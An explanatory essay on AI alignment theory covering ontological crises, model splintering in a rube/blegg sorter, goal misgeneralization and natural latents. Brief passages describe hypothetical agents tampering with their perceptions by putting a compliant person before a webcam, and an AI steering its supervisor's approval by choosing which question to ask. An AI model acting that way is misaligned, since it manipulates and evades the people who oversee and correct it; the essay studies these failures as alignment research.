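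The problem is harder for people than for the diamond maker in one respect. The diamond maker could avoid its question, with almost no loss, by never making diamond from carbon-14. People already keep chimpanzees in zoos and laboratories, so they have to decide how to treat them. But people can consult other values, such as a dislike of suffering, while an agent that wants only diamond has no other values to consult.

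Yudkowsky allowed that part of rebinding might be purely technical. If carbon-12 were the only form of carbon, an agent would still need a way to get from "type 6" to "six protons and six neutrons", but this might not involve any value judgement. Researchers could look for a procedure that handles the clear cases and flags the doubtful ones. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, likewise argues that ontology identification covers many problems that vary in difficulty and need different methods.

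If the doubtful cases depend on values, no amount of purely factual training can settle them. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises this point about systems that would learn to translate concepts from human answers to objective questions. If translation requires understanding human values, and the designers deliberately kept values out of the data, that understanding must have come from somewhere else. One commenter suggested that it comes from assuming there is a true boundary for the system to find. That assumption may be reasonable for a question such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. But people disagree about where the boundary ought to be for chimpanzees, so there may be no true boundary to find.

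### Asking the programmers

If the old goal does not settle the matter, the agent could ask the people who gave it the goal. Arbital's article recommends this over having the agent pursue an average of all the possible meanings, especially when the meanings call for different plans. Programmers who had never thought about carbon-14 could think about it when the agent asked, and they would make the value judgement.

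But if the goal includes the instruction "when in doubt, ask the programmers", then "programmer" also needs a counterpart in the new ontology. Yudkowsky imagined an agent that has learned that programmers are made of carbon atoms and can now find only quantum fields. It would have to find a programmer before it could ask how to reinterpret "programmer". LessWrong's tutorial describes this as an important reason to work on the problem, because a single failure could damage both the goal and the means of correcting it.

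AIXI-atomic would have this same problem if its programmers had defined themselves as arrangements of classical atoms. After seeing evidence of nuclear physics, it would regard the people in the laboratory as patterns in a computer's memory and seek guidance from programmers in the world outside.

A commenter on Arbital's article replied that nobody would define a programmer that way. The commenter argued that an agent would learn what programmers are from experience, as people do, and could relearn the concept by the same process under the new physics. Its beliefs about who the programmers are might even help it work out the new physics. Six months later the commenter still thought this was a serious objection and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it independently. The commenter agreed that it is hard to get agents to care about things in the real world, but thought diamonds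 were a strange way to approach the problem because the example makes it tempting to write out a model of the world by hand.

This reply works well for ordinary cases. A child who learns about atoms doesn't lose track of her parents. But an agent that identifies programmers by what it perceives may have a reason to tamper with its perceptions. If "programmer" means whoever appears on a certain webcam, the agent could put someone compliant in front of it. If the concept is general enough to survive a change of webcam, it refers to something in the outside world, and the agent again has to find that thing in its model. Arbital's article suggests defining the programmers as the agents who caused the AI's code to exist, a definition that might be easier to carry over.

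The regress seems less threatening once we separate clear cases from doubtful ones. An agent can recognise some clear examples of programmers without a perfect definition, and it can ask them about the doubtful cases. The regress is dangerous when the agent loses every example at once, as AIXI-atomic does. It may not even notice that it needs help, because its utility function still gives a definite score to every universe it believes possible.

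### When it makes sense to freeze an ontology

A fixed ontology can still be a good choice despite AIXI-atomic's failure, because an agent that never restates its goal can never mistranslate it. Arbital's article notes that designers might avoid the problem with a limited system that runs on known algorithms, does not improve itself, and represents the world in a format that never changes suddenly. They might also avoid it if most updates to the system's representation left the important concepts unchanged, or if programmers could read the updates as fast as the system made them. For example, a warehouse robot that never needs to know what boxes are made of can safely keep its original concept of a box.

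Freezing also preserves the programmers' mistakes. According to the revision history of Yudkowsky's article, early versions defined diamond as carbon bound to three other carbon atoms, which describes graphite. Someone later changed "three" to "four". An agent that had locked in the original wording would have made graphite instead of diamond.

A compromise would be to freeze only the concepts the agent uses to assign value and let it model everything else as it likes. It could study quarks but would have to judge the results in terms of type-6 atoms. This avoids the fantasy of a giant computer, but the agent would need a rule for deciding which collections of quarks count as type-6 atoms, and any such rule is a translation. The designers would have to write that rule before anyone had discovered quarks, or leave the agent to work it out.

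A commenter in an online forum argued that if designers specify an agent's goal and its possible hypotheses in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. Surprising evidence would either confuse it more and more or lead it to explain what it sees in the old terms, and in both cases the utility function would still apply. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, switches from one model to another.

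This is a fair description of AIXI-atomic, which can always choose an action. But the commenter also conceded that the utility function might no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers intended. Only the designers could then see the problem, and AIXI-atomic would keep acting regardless. De Blanc's agent at least stops planning until someone has translated its goal, which gives its designers a chance to step in.

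The commenter also thought it unlikely that anyone would build such an agent, and Yudkowsky's articles support this view. A realistic agent would have limited computing power, so it would keep reorganising its model to be more efficient. It might find a quicker way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics. A utility function that looked for the number 6 would then find nothing, although the agent's beliefs about diamonds had hardly changed.

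### Can an agent with a fixed goal do radical science?

Some writers doubt that a powerful agent could keep a fixed goal. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, started from how people cope when their picture of the world collapses. A person does not have a single utility function. Someone who has just woken up, is hungry, or has spent an hour imagining a friend's point of view will react differently to the same discovery. Only some of these reactions prove workable, and the person gradually merges them. The person's values shift in the process, and Gillis argued that this looseness lets people survive ontological crises.

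If a mind can survive ontological crises only by being open to value drift, then any mind capable of radical science must be open to it. Gillis used this conclusion to argue against the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The usual illustration is an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Gillis thought that an AI rigid enough to keep paperclips as its goal would be unable to make the discoveries it needed to overpower humanity, and that an AI able to make them would have moved on to some other goal, though not necessarily a safer one.

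One reply, from the Alignment Forum's page on the thesis, is that an agent does not need to value curiosity for its own sake. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a competent paperclip maker will study electromagnetism. Any strategy that would help a more curious agent do better is one the paperclip maker can adopt too. This explains why such an agent would do research, but it does not answer Gillis's main point, which is that an agent may have good reason to investigate and still find afterward that "paperclip" no longer means anything in its model.

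AIXI-atomic is a better counterexample. It never revises its goal, and it predicts nuclear experiments perfectly well, but only because it has unlimited computing power and can treat all of modern physics as a program running on an imaginary machine. So a mind with fixed values has at least one way to cope with a scientific revolution, but the method is impractical and does not produce any diamonds.

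Gillis also counts any change to a utility function as drift. But an agent that replaces "type 6" with "six protons" has changed its utility function and still wants the same stones. Radical scientific discoveries may well require an agent to restate its values in new terms, but that doesn't mean it must stop caring about what it cared about before. Physics students, for example, learn that solid objects are mostly not what they seemed, and few of them change their preferences as a result.

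*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, makes a weaker claim that is harder to dismiss. It accepts that a paperclip maker could keep its goal through repeated scientific revolutions, but points out that it would take effort to keep translating between fundamental physics and a human-scale concept of bent wire. The amount of effort probably depends on the concept. Physicists have a short description of carbon in terms of protons, so an agent could check for it easily. No one has a comparable description of a person, so an agent that cared about people would have to do a much harder translation every time its model changed.

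## A sorter whose one category becomes four features

The diamond maker's remaining rules for "carbon" classified every natural diamond the same way and differed only on carbon-14. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a general account of how a goal comes to have several readings like this, which he called model splintering. His main example, borrowed from Yudkowsky, is a factory where a machine sorts two kinds of object. "Rubes" are smooth red cubes that contain palladium, and "bleggs" are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow in the dark. A supervisor who goes by colour alone has trained the machine to pick out the rubes.

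### Models, refinements and refactorings

Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides, describes a model with three components:

M = {F, E, Q}.

F is a set of features, such as an object's colour. E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to hold, described in terms of those features. Q is a probability distribution that relates the features, so that someone who knows a few can predict others. In the ideal gas law, for example, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, and Q gives any one of them from the other three. E covers only ordinary conditions, since the law fails in extreme ones.

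A refinement is a new model that covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by adding a feature, the volume of the molecules, which varies from gas to gas. This splits the single environment "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" into several, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. A map q takes each back to the old environment by ignoring the new feature.

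A refactoring of a reward function R is a reward function R* on the refined model that gives every old case its old score:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)), for every new environment e* that has an old counterpart.

This looks like de Blanc's formula, but his φ has to match every new state with old ones. Armstrong's q can leave some new environments without a counterpart, and Armstrong's formula then doesn't constrain their scores.

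### One furry cube

Suppose the sorter's first model has colour as its only feature, and its reward is the number of red objects it picks out. Its refined model has four features: red, smooth, cube and dark (meaning that the object does not glow). In the factory these always go together, so the sorter could count any one of them and earn exactly the old reward. It could also count a weighted mixture:

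R* = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1.

An ordinary rube has all four features and scores 1, while an ordinary blegg has none and scores 0. The weights can also be negative. In one of Armstrong's examples, the sorter gives 1 point for being a cube and half a point each for being smooth and dark, and subtracts 1 point for being red.

Now a red, dark cube with fur comes down the line. The table also includes a red, dark, furry egg, which appears on Armstrong's slides with a question mark beside it.

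| Object | Red only | Smooth only | Equal weights | Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, dark, furry cube | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red, dark, furry egg | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The furry cube lacks only smoothness, so its score is always 1 − β. Since β can be any number, so can the score. Agreement on old cases puts no limit on how the sorter might treat this object.

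The test is still worth applying, because a sorter that threw away ordinary rubes would fail it and would plainly have lost its goal. Keeping a value therefore requires agreement on old cases, except for a few objects that the supervisor labelled wrongly, but this agreement is far from sufficient.

A bad rule can also go unnoticed for a long time. If the sorter that penalises redness sees only that an object is red, it will infer from Q that the object is also a smooth, dark cube. The total comes to 1, and the sorter correctly treats the object as a rube.

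A reward splinters when an object might turn up that has some of a category's usual features but not others. Under Armstrong's first definition, a single furry rube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs is enough. Adding features does not splinter the reward by itself. If the sorter learns to tell reddish-purple rubes from red ones, it can count both, because they are all smooth, dark cubes.

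### What "simply" has to do

That definition is far too strict. Suppose an ordinary rube arrives tomorrow. The rule "count every red object except that one" matches the old reward on everything the sorter has seen so far, but differs from "count every red object" on tomorrow's rube. By the first definition, then, the reward splinters whenever a new rube arrives, even an ordinary one.

Armstrong compared such rules to "grue", a colour that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if people examine it before a certain future date and find it green, or if they don't examine it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't work out from the emeralds alone which word to use in predicting the next one.

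To exclude these rules, Armstrong considered only "natural" refactorings. A natural refactoring roughly matches the old reward on old cases and can be stated simply in terms of the new features. A reward splinters when several natural refactorings give substantially different scores and none stands out. He admitted that the definition contains weaselly terms, including "simply". He suggested that the word might refer to the length of a computer program but did not settle on a measure.

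"Simply" works well against arbitrary exceptions, since "every red object except that one" is longer than "every red object". It doesn't help choose between red objects and cubes, which are equally simple to describe. For objects with mixed features, the answer depends on how someone happened to list the features. Under equal weights, the red, dark, furry egg has two of the four features and scores 0.5. If the sorter replaced "smooth" with two features, "smooth to the touch" and "smooth to look at", the egg would have two out of five and score 0.4. A sorter that accepts anything scoring at least 0.5 would now reject the egg, although it had learned nothing new about it.

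Sometimes people want the exception. One reader of Armstrong's account imagined a manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A good sorter should leave those two objects where they are, but to do so it needs a rule that singles out particular objects, which a natural refactoring avoids. The sorter would need information about visitors and display cases before that rule looked reasonable.

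Daniel Filan raised a similar point in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Filan wants a high bank balance. His behavior so far would also fit wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a growing public record of transactions, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Armstrong replied that if Filan really had this preference, it should show in what he says or does. He might have talked about cashing out on that date, or called Bitcoin evil. Without such evidence, Armstrong said, an AI should ignore the possibility, as scientists ignore grue.

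This is a sensible way to treat blockchains, but it works only if we already know which changes are relevant. Filan contrasted the growing blockchain with an event that switches off everyone's consciousness. Both add something new to the world, and Armstrong conceded that we use human judgement to decide which one matters.

### Letting new data suggest the readings

By the time of the interview, Armstrong was working at the company Aligned AI on what he called concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where its old features no longer go together. He had partly answered the question of which readings an AI should consider.

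His example uses pictures that each contain two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the training pictures both digits are 0 or both are 1, and the label is the digit they share. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could just as well use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. But if it is also given many unlabelled pictures with a 0 and a 1 in either order, it learns that the top and bottom digits vary separately while the fragments of each digit stay together. The label then has two useful readings, as the top digit or as the bottom digit. If the new pictures had instead mixed the left and right halves of digits, the computer would have learned different features.

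So an AI can draw up a short list without a perfect definition of simplicity, by looking at which features sometimes appear separately. *CoinRun* (2023) describes several methods of this type, which train a collection of candidate models and then choose one to use. DivDis, for example, trains a single network with several outputs and penalises them for giving overlapping information about unlabelled examples. Aligned AI's own algorithm, ACE, also uses unlabelled data to find different readings.

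The paper takes its name from its test case, a simple platform game. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, and agents tend to learn to run right. When researchers move the coin, the agents run past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its designers specified the right one. A diverse set of candidates might include both "get the coin" and "go right". Both fit the training levels equally well, so the information that selects the coin has to come from elsewhere.

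### Two copies that learn in different orders

Ordinary refactoring is transitive. If a second reward function refactors the first, and a third refactors the second, then the third agrees with the first on all of the original cases. Armstrong found that natural refactoring need not be transitive, so a chain of natural refactorings can end at a reward function that is not a natural refactoring of the first.

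In the training environment of his example, every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. In the general environment, colour and shape are independent. The smaller set of features contains only colour, and the larger one contains colour and shape. The original reward is defined in the training environment using the smaller set, and it counts red objects.

The example also extends to copies, which Armstrong did not discuss. Suppose a company copies its sorter just after training. It sends one copy, with a camera that registers only colour, to a warehouse that holds objects in every combination of colour and shape. It keeps the other copy in the original factory and gives it a better camera that also registers shape. A month later, the warehouse copy gets the better camera and the factory copy moves to the warehouse. Both have now learned that objects have shapes and that colour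 and shape can vary separately.

The warehouse copy spends its first month picking out red objects, unable to tell that some of them are eggs. Counting red objects is the only simple rule available to it, so extending the old reward to the warehouse this way looks natural. When it receives the new camera, it again has one natural choice, which is to keep counting red objects. It has already been accepting red eggs and rejecting blue cubes, so switching to counting cubes would contradict a month of its own decisions.

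The new camera changes nothing at first for the factory copy, because "count red objects" and "count cubes" pick out the same objects in the factory. When the copy reaches the warehouse and sees a blue cube, it finds that its training fits both rules. Without help, it may settle on counting cubes.

Suppose each copy sorts the same 100 objects, 25 of each combination. One picks out the 50 red objects and the other picks out the 50 cubes. A manager who checked only the totals would see no difference, but the copies would have made opposite decisions about half the objects.

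Each step the warehouse copy took would pass as a refinement. It first applied an unchanged rule to more objects, then described those objects in more detail without reversing any earlier verdict. But together the two steps committed it to colour over shape, a choice that neither the programmers nor the copy ever considered. The commitment arose in the first month, when the sorter's own guesses about red eggs became "old cases" that any later rule had to respect. The factory copy is in a better position, though it seems more confused, because it can detect that there is a choice to make.

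Armstrong proposes checking for splintering by comparing each new model directly with the model of the training environment, rather than with the latest refactoring. If the warehouse copy did this after getting its new camera, it would find that its supervisor's labels were consistent with both "cube" and "red object". To do this, it would need to have kept those labels and be able to distinguish them from its own.

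The remedy is slightly at odds with the rest of Armstrong's approach. He thought researchers spent too much effort on approximating an ideal model of everything and too little on the move from one imperfect model to the next. He argued that a sorter needs to handle only the strange objects it is likely to meet and can deal with later surprises when they arise. But his own example shows that a sorter can't treat each surprise in isolation, because handling one well may depend on remembering the very first model.

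One critic objected that Armstrong was combining two different problems. When a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs is given a white cat, the input is unfamiliar, but the classifier's features haven't changed. The critic would reserve the term "splintering" for cases where a system revises its own features. The distinction helps in designing safeguards, since a company might handle the first problem by controlling which objects reach its sorter and the second by controlling how the sorter updates its model. But the copies' rules diverge only after both kinds of change, so a safeguard that monitors only one would miss part of the process.

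Real agents can diverge with even less cause. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze where either the colour or the shape of an object could identify the goal. Earlier work had suggested that such agents prefer colour. Over more than 10 million test episodes, the researchers found that the agents had learned to detect the object through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining by the same procedure with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, could change an agent's preference.

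This is good evidence that training can leave a goal undetermined and that chance can then settle it, but it does not test the order of learning itself. If order affects the result, at least one of the copies has added something that wasn't in its original goal. It hasn't necessarily lost anything, since the supervisor may have wanted red objects all along, in which case the warehouse copy was lucky. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a sorter with a built-in bias towards shape would settle on cubes in either order.

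### Caution when the readings conflict

Armstrong's advice is that an AI should become more cautious when its reward splinters, and very cautious when it splinters badly. His follow-up, *Reward splintering for AI design*, offers a way to measure how bad the splintering is. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r), which is higher if r fits the labelled examples closely and is simple. Let m(r) be the most that the AI could expect to score if it cared only about r. The measure is

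Σ f(r)·m(r) − m( Σ f(r)·r ), summing over the candidates.

The first term adds up what the AI could get by pursuing each candidate separately. The second is what it could get by pursuing all of them at once.

Suppose the sorter orders 100 objects and gives the readings "red objects" and "cubes" a weight of one half each. If it can order rubes, it scores 100 on both readings at once, and the measure is 100 − 100 = 0. The readings differ, but ordering rubes is best whichever is right. If the supplier has only red eggs and blue cubes, the sorter could still score 100 on either reading alone, but any order averages 50 across the two, so the measure rises to 100 − 50 = 50.

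Averaging the two scores doesn't help the sorter decide what to buy in that case, because every order scores 50. A cautious sorter could maximise the lower of its two scores, which means ordering 50 of each. Adding the logarithms of the scores, which Armstrong suggested in the interview, leads to the same order. With either method, the sorter gives up some possible gain to avoid losing everything by picking the wrong reading.

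Compromise between readings fails when one favours more of something and another favours less, because nothing counts as good on both. Armstrong told AXRP that combining readings in this way was "more a placeholder than a full method". He had also considered penalising an AI for creating any situation unlike its training, so that an AI told to make people happy would not replace them with cheerful robots. Taken literally, the penalty would apply to everything the AI did after training ended, because the date alone would differ from those in training.

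An AI also has to detect the splintering before it can be cautious. The critic who separated the two kinds of change said that machine learning already has many ways to measure uncertainty, which suppress many kinds of failure but shouldn't be expected to catch every dangerous situation in advance. Armstrong answered that detection was a matter of degree, and that he was more interested in automating what an AI does next. The objection matters for the warehouse copy, which scored red eggs with complete confidence during its first month because it had no feature that could have revealed anything odd about them.

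### Asking for help

The other obvious response is to ask people, ideally about the cases that best distinguish between the leading candidates. The sorter could, for example, show its supervisor a picture of a blue cube. The supervisor could classify it in a second, and the sorter would gain a label that its training lacked.

Asking becomes less reliable as the AI gets better at predicting the answers. If the sorter knows that its supervisor will say yes to both "Should I keep collecting red things?" and "Should I keep collecting cubes?", it can choose its own goal by choosing which question to ask, and a person will still approve it. Armstrong suggested training the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions. But a sufficiently capable AI could predict those lessons too, and so influence them. At that point, he wrote, people would have nothing left to teach it, and it would have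 to extend its goals by its own judgement, preferably with an extra layer of caution.

More learning can also make questions unnecessary. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a hypothetical AI that is both a police officer and a social worker, with rewards for enforcing the law and for making people happy. When the two conflict, it doesn't know what to do. If it later forms the concept of what its programmers approve of, it can treat both rewards as special cases of that and resolve the conflict. It's hard to tell from the rewards alone whether this preserves the original goals or replaces them with a wish to please the programmers, because approval fits all the old examples too.

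### Homer's honour

The supervisor knows what a rube is for, so the sorter's uncertainty is only a gap in its instructions. Armstrong distinguished this from cases where people's own concept splinters and they have no ready answer. He asked what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built an AI and Homer had told it to increase people's honour.

People in an honour culture probably felt that honour was one definite thing. The concept has since separated into reputation, rank, chastity, personal integrity, readiness for revenge and more. These parts could already conflict in Homer's time. The *Iliad* begins with Agamemnon, who has the higher rank, taking a prize that Achilles won by fighting. Homer might have rejected both an AI that increased honour by making everyone famous and one that did so by making everyone honest, because each would have kept only one part of the old concept.

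Armstrong argued that telling Homer to use our concepts instead would not help, because ours will split too. He expected this to happen to the concept of happiness. Today a happy person usually has friends, a continuous memory and a sense of who they are, and nobody can say in advance which of these a very different mind would need to count as happy. He thought people would have to choose. Some choices are clearly worse than others, such as one that counts a statue of a smiling person as happy.

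Doctors have already had to make a choice like this about death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, which reliably went with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. In an example from *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a police AI that kept this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Most people now use brain death instead, and they would have to revise the definition again if surgeons learned to rebuild brains. *Concept Extrapolation* recommends extending a concept in a way that preserves as much of its meaning as possible. That works for transplants, because the old definition mattered mainly as a sign that someone would never recover, and transplant patients can recover. Honour has no such single purpose, so two people could follow the same advice and still disagree about which part of its meaning to preserve.

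## Temperature, a concept that survives a change of theory

Temperature has survived better as a single concept than honour, which split into several as people learned to distinguish its parts. A chemist in 1900 who believed in indivisible atoms and a physicist today who believes in quantum fields could read the same thermometer and agree that a room was at 20 degrees.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition under which a concept is guaranteed to survive a change of theory, provided the new theory meets two assumptions. An agent can check the condition using only its old model, whereas De Blanc's matching of structures and Armstrong's refactorings both require the new model as well.

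The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them differently. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the problem that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have completely different internal structures. Alice wants to be certain that she can express her concept in Bob's terms, whatever they are. In an ontological crisis, Alice would be the agent before it changes its model, and Bob would be the same agent afterwards.

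### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable, or latent, is something an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Temperature can be a latent for a gas. Suppose the gas in a sealed container has settled to an even temperature. Let Λ be that temperature, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two chunks of the gas that are far apart and each contain very many molecules.

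Someone who doesn't know the temperature can learn about one chunk by examining the other, because fast molecules here suggest fast molecules there. Once they know the temperature, the other chunk has nothing more to teach them. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The other condition is redundancy. Either chunk is enough by itself to work out the temperature, so there are two rules, f₁ and f₂, that give the same answer:

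Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent is a latent that meets both conditions. The speed of one particular molecule in the left chunk fails redundancy, because nobody could work it out from the right chunk. "The gas is hotter than 20 degrees" passes redundancy but fails mediation, since among gases hotter than 20 degrees, a very hot left chunk still suggests a very hot right chunk.

Whether redundancy and mediation hold depends on how the gas is divided into chunks. Redundancy fails if the chunks are too small, because a single molecule may be fast in a cold gas or slow in a hot one. Chunks that touch can influence each other directly, and then mediation fails.

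### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about everything else. It also assumes that each agent's latent mediates, which means that it accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

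Suppose first that Alice's latent is natural, and that Bob can't tell from his own latent whether the temperature is 20 or 21 degrees. He could find out by examining either the left chunk or the right chunk, and the two would always agree. He could therefore learn something about the right chunk from the left chunk that he couldn't learn from his latent. But this is impossible because his latent mediates between the chunks, so he must already be able to work out the temperature from it.

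The other direction assumes that Alice's latent must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob may use X₁ itself, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by hearing X₁ again. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob may also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are redundancy. Her latent also mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

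The argument from 20 and 21 degrees requires Alice's latent to be redundant and Bob's to mediate, but it doesn't require Alice's to mediate. "Hotter than 20 degrees" therefore also carries over, though it is not a natural latent. An agent that wants to know whether a concept it values will survive should check above all whether separate parts of the world each reveal it.

### Two batches of coin flips

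These conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that allows for errors. They measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually give the same answer and are likely to differ only if the coin is close to fair. Someone who sees just one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other batch's answer.

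The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates with no error. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias can work out Carol's answer for a batch to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors more closely halves this bound, and a direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

The coin is also a small example of an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent's old model contains only "heads-heavy" and "tails-heavy" coins, and its new model gives every coin a bias between 0 and 1. If the agent wanted heads-heavy coins, it can still pick them out in the new model, though with some doubt about nearly fair coins.

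### From a concept to a value

If an agent can work out an old concept from its new latent, it can also translate any utility function it defined on that concept. De Blanc's formula does this once the agent has a map from the new latent to the old temperature. Here the agent can get that map by taking a state described in new terms, predicting what it would observe at X₁, and applying f₁, its old rule for working out the temperature from X₁. It doesn't have to compare the structure of the two models.

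When an agent moves from classical to quantum physics, X₁ and X₂ have to be things that both models predict, not the positions and speeds of classical atoms, which the new model may not contain. They could be, for example, an hour of readings from thermometers at opposite ends of the room. The agent can then look for quantum states in which both thermometers would read 20.

A goal that defines temperature by the motion of atoms does worse. In classical physics, a fixed formula links the average energy of that motion to the thermometer reading. In quantum physics, atoms keep some motion however cold they get. Carbon atoms in diamond keep so much that the classical formula would give a diamond ring in a 20-degree room a temperature of several hundred degrees. An agent that carried over this formula, rather than what the thermometers have in common, might try to cool the ring.

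If a valued concept fails redundancy, the agent has no guarantee that the concept will survive every possible new ontology. Suppose the agent wants a vase at the left end of the room to stay whole, and X₁ and X₂ are the states of the left and right ends. If Bob used X₂ as his latent, he could not express the goal. But an agent in a crisis faces only one new ontology, and any theory that physicists would take seriously still allows for vases. The agent can also choose different observables, such as two photographs of the vase from different angles, each of which would show whether it was whole.

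Redundancy cannot help with some goals. Nothing the nursing robot could sense revealed which of its two dark rooms it was in, so redundancy would fail there whichever observables were chosen. This is one way to explain why de Blanc's matching could swap the rooms.

Even when a concept carries over perfectly, the agent may stop valuing it. An agent that keeps a nursery at 20 degrees might learn that babies do equally well at 18 and reasonably lower the thermostat, while still understanding what 20 degrees is. An agent that someone has tampered with might also understand what 20 degrees is but no longer care. Natural latents can rule out only one cause of value drift, the loss of the concept itself.

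### How much the approximations matter

A small amount of noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss and a copy of its result. The result is an exact natural latent because it can be read from either record and explains why they match. If a fresh toss replaces the copy 1 percent of the time, the two records still share about 0.955 bits of information, but no fact about the toss can be worked out with certainty from each record on its own.

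Some error can also remain however much data there is. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) considers two equally long runs of rolls of a die with an unknown bias. Seeing the second run doubles the sample and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information however long the runs are. The same reasoning applies to Carol's coin, so estimating its exact bias from one batch leaves an error of at least about half a bit.

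The missing half bit hardly matters for most values, because with longer runs it concerns ever finer decimal places of the bias, and few goals depend on those. The error is much smaller for Carol's coarser question of whether the coin favours heads. Similarly, an agent that wants a room "at about 20 degrees" has a more durable goal than an agent that cares about the sixth decimal place.

A small error in bits can still do harm once the agent acts. Almost all the uncertainty about which coins are heads-heavy is about nearly fair coins. If those are the cheapest to make, an agent that produces heads-heavy coins will make mostly those, and the old and new concepts will disagree far more often than the average implied. The bound holds for the probabilities the agent started with, which its own choices can change.

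The assumption that Alice and Bob agree causes a deeper problem, because an agent usually changes its model in order to make different predictions. The theorem requires agreement only on X₁ and X₂, but that agreement must be exact. A classical agent and its quantum successor can therefore disagree about radium, but not even slightly about thermometers. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust to Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, two agents watch a channel that carries a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

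About 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move either agent to the other's view. Yet an almost perfect natural latent is the entire message for one agent and nothing for the other. So a small difference in predictions, measured this way, doesn't guarantee a small difference in natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell proved a bound for one way of constructing latents, but described the bound as mediocre.

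One commenter doubted that this was a defect. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how a whole field thinks about the brain, so a few bits of evidence should be able to change an agent's concepts. This argument defends the theory well as an account of learning, but it is less reassuring when the agent has values, because the agent may have cared about the message it now believes never got through.

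### Suffering, fairness and the self

The gas is an easy case, but it is much less clear that the things people care about most meet the conditions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter noted that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining.

Suffering shows the difficulty. Let X₁ be a person's behaviour and X₂ their brain activity. Usually each indicates fairly well whether the person is in pain. But a surgical patient who wakes under a paralysing drug may be in agony and unable to move. Behaviour alone does not reveal this pain, so redundancy fails in one of the cases where it matters most that an agent recognise suffering. Recordings from two parts of the brain might be better observables, but someone would have to choose them, and they would not work for a mind without a brain.

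Suffering may also have several parts. Some signs of it are common to all mammals, while others, such as spoken complaints, occur only in people. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains a theory by Sam Eisenstat that allows a separate latent for each group of observables. When the fit is perfect, two agents who model the same observables will agree on each latent taken together with the broader ones above it. Wentworth and Lorell's result about two natural latents is the special case with a single latent. An agent could in principle use this theory to carry over what all mammals share and treat the human part separately, but it would still have to decide how much each part mattered.

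Fairness fails in another way. Suppose Ann and Ben divide a cake, and an agent cares that they get equal shares. Let X₁ be the size of Ann's share and X₂ the size of Ben's. Equality is a relation between the two shares, so the agent can't tell from either number alone whether the division was equal, unless it also knows the size of the cake.

The agent could use people's opinions as its observables instead. Polls of two large groups might each show clearly that most people think Ann and Ben should get the same. The concept of what people call fair would then carry over. The agent keeps its value if it wanted to do what people call fair, but if it thought people could be wrong about fairness, it has replaced that value with majority opinion.

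The concept of the self works fairly well in ordinary life. Much of what links a person's state of mind this year to their state of mind next year is lasting character and memory, which a friend could recognise in either year. This link weakens over decades, and it no longer picks out one individual if someone copies the person, because both copies have the same character and memories.

### Do different minds share concepts?

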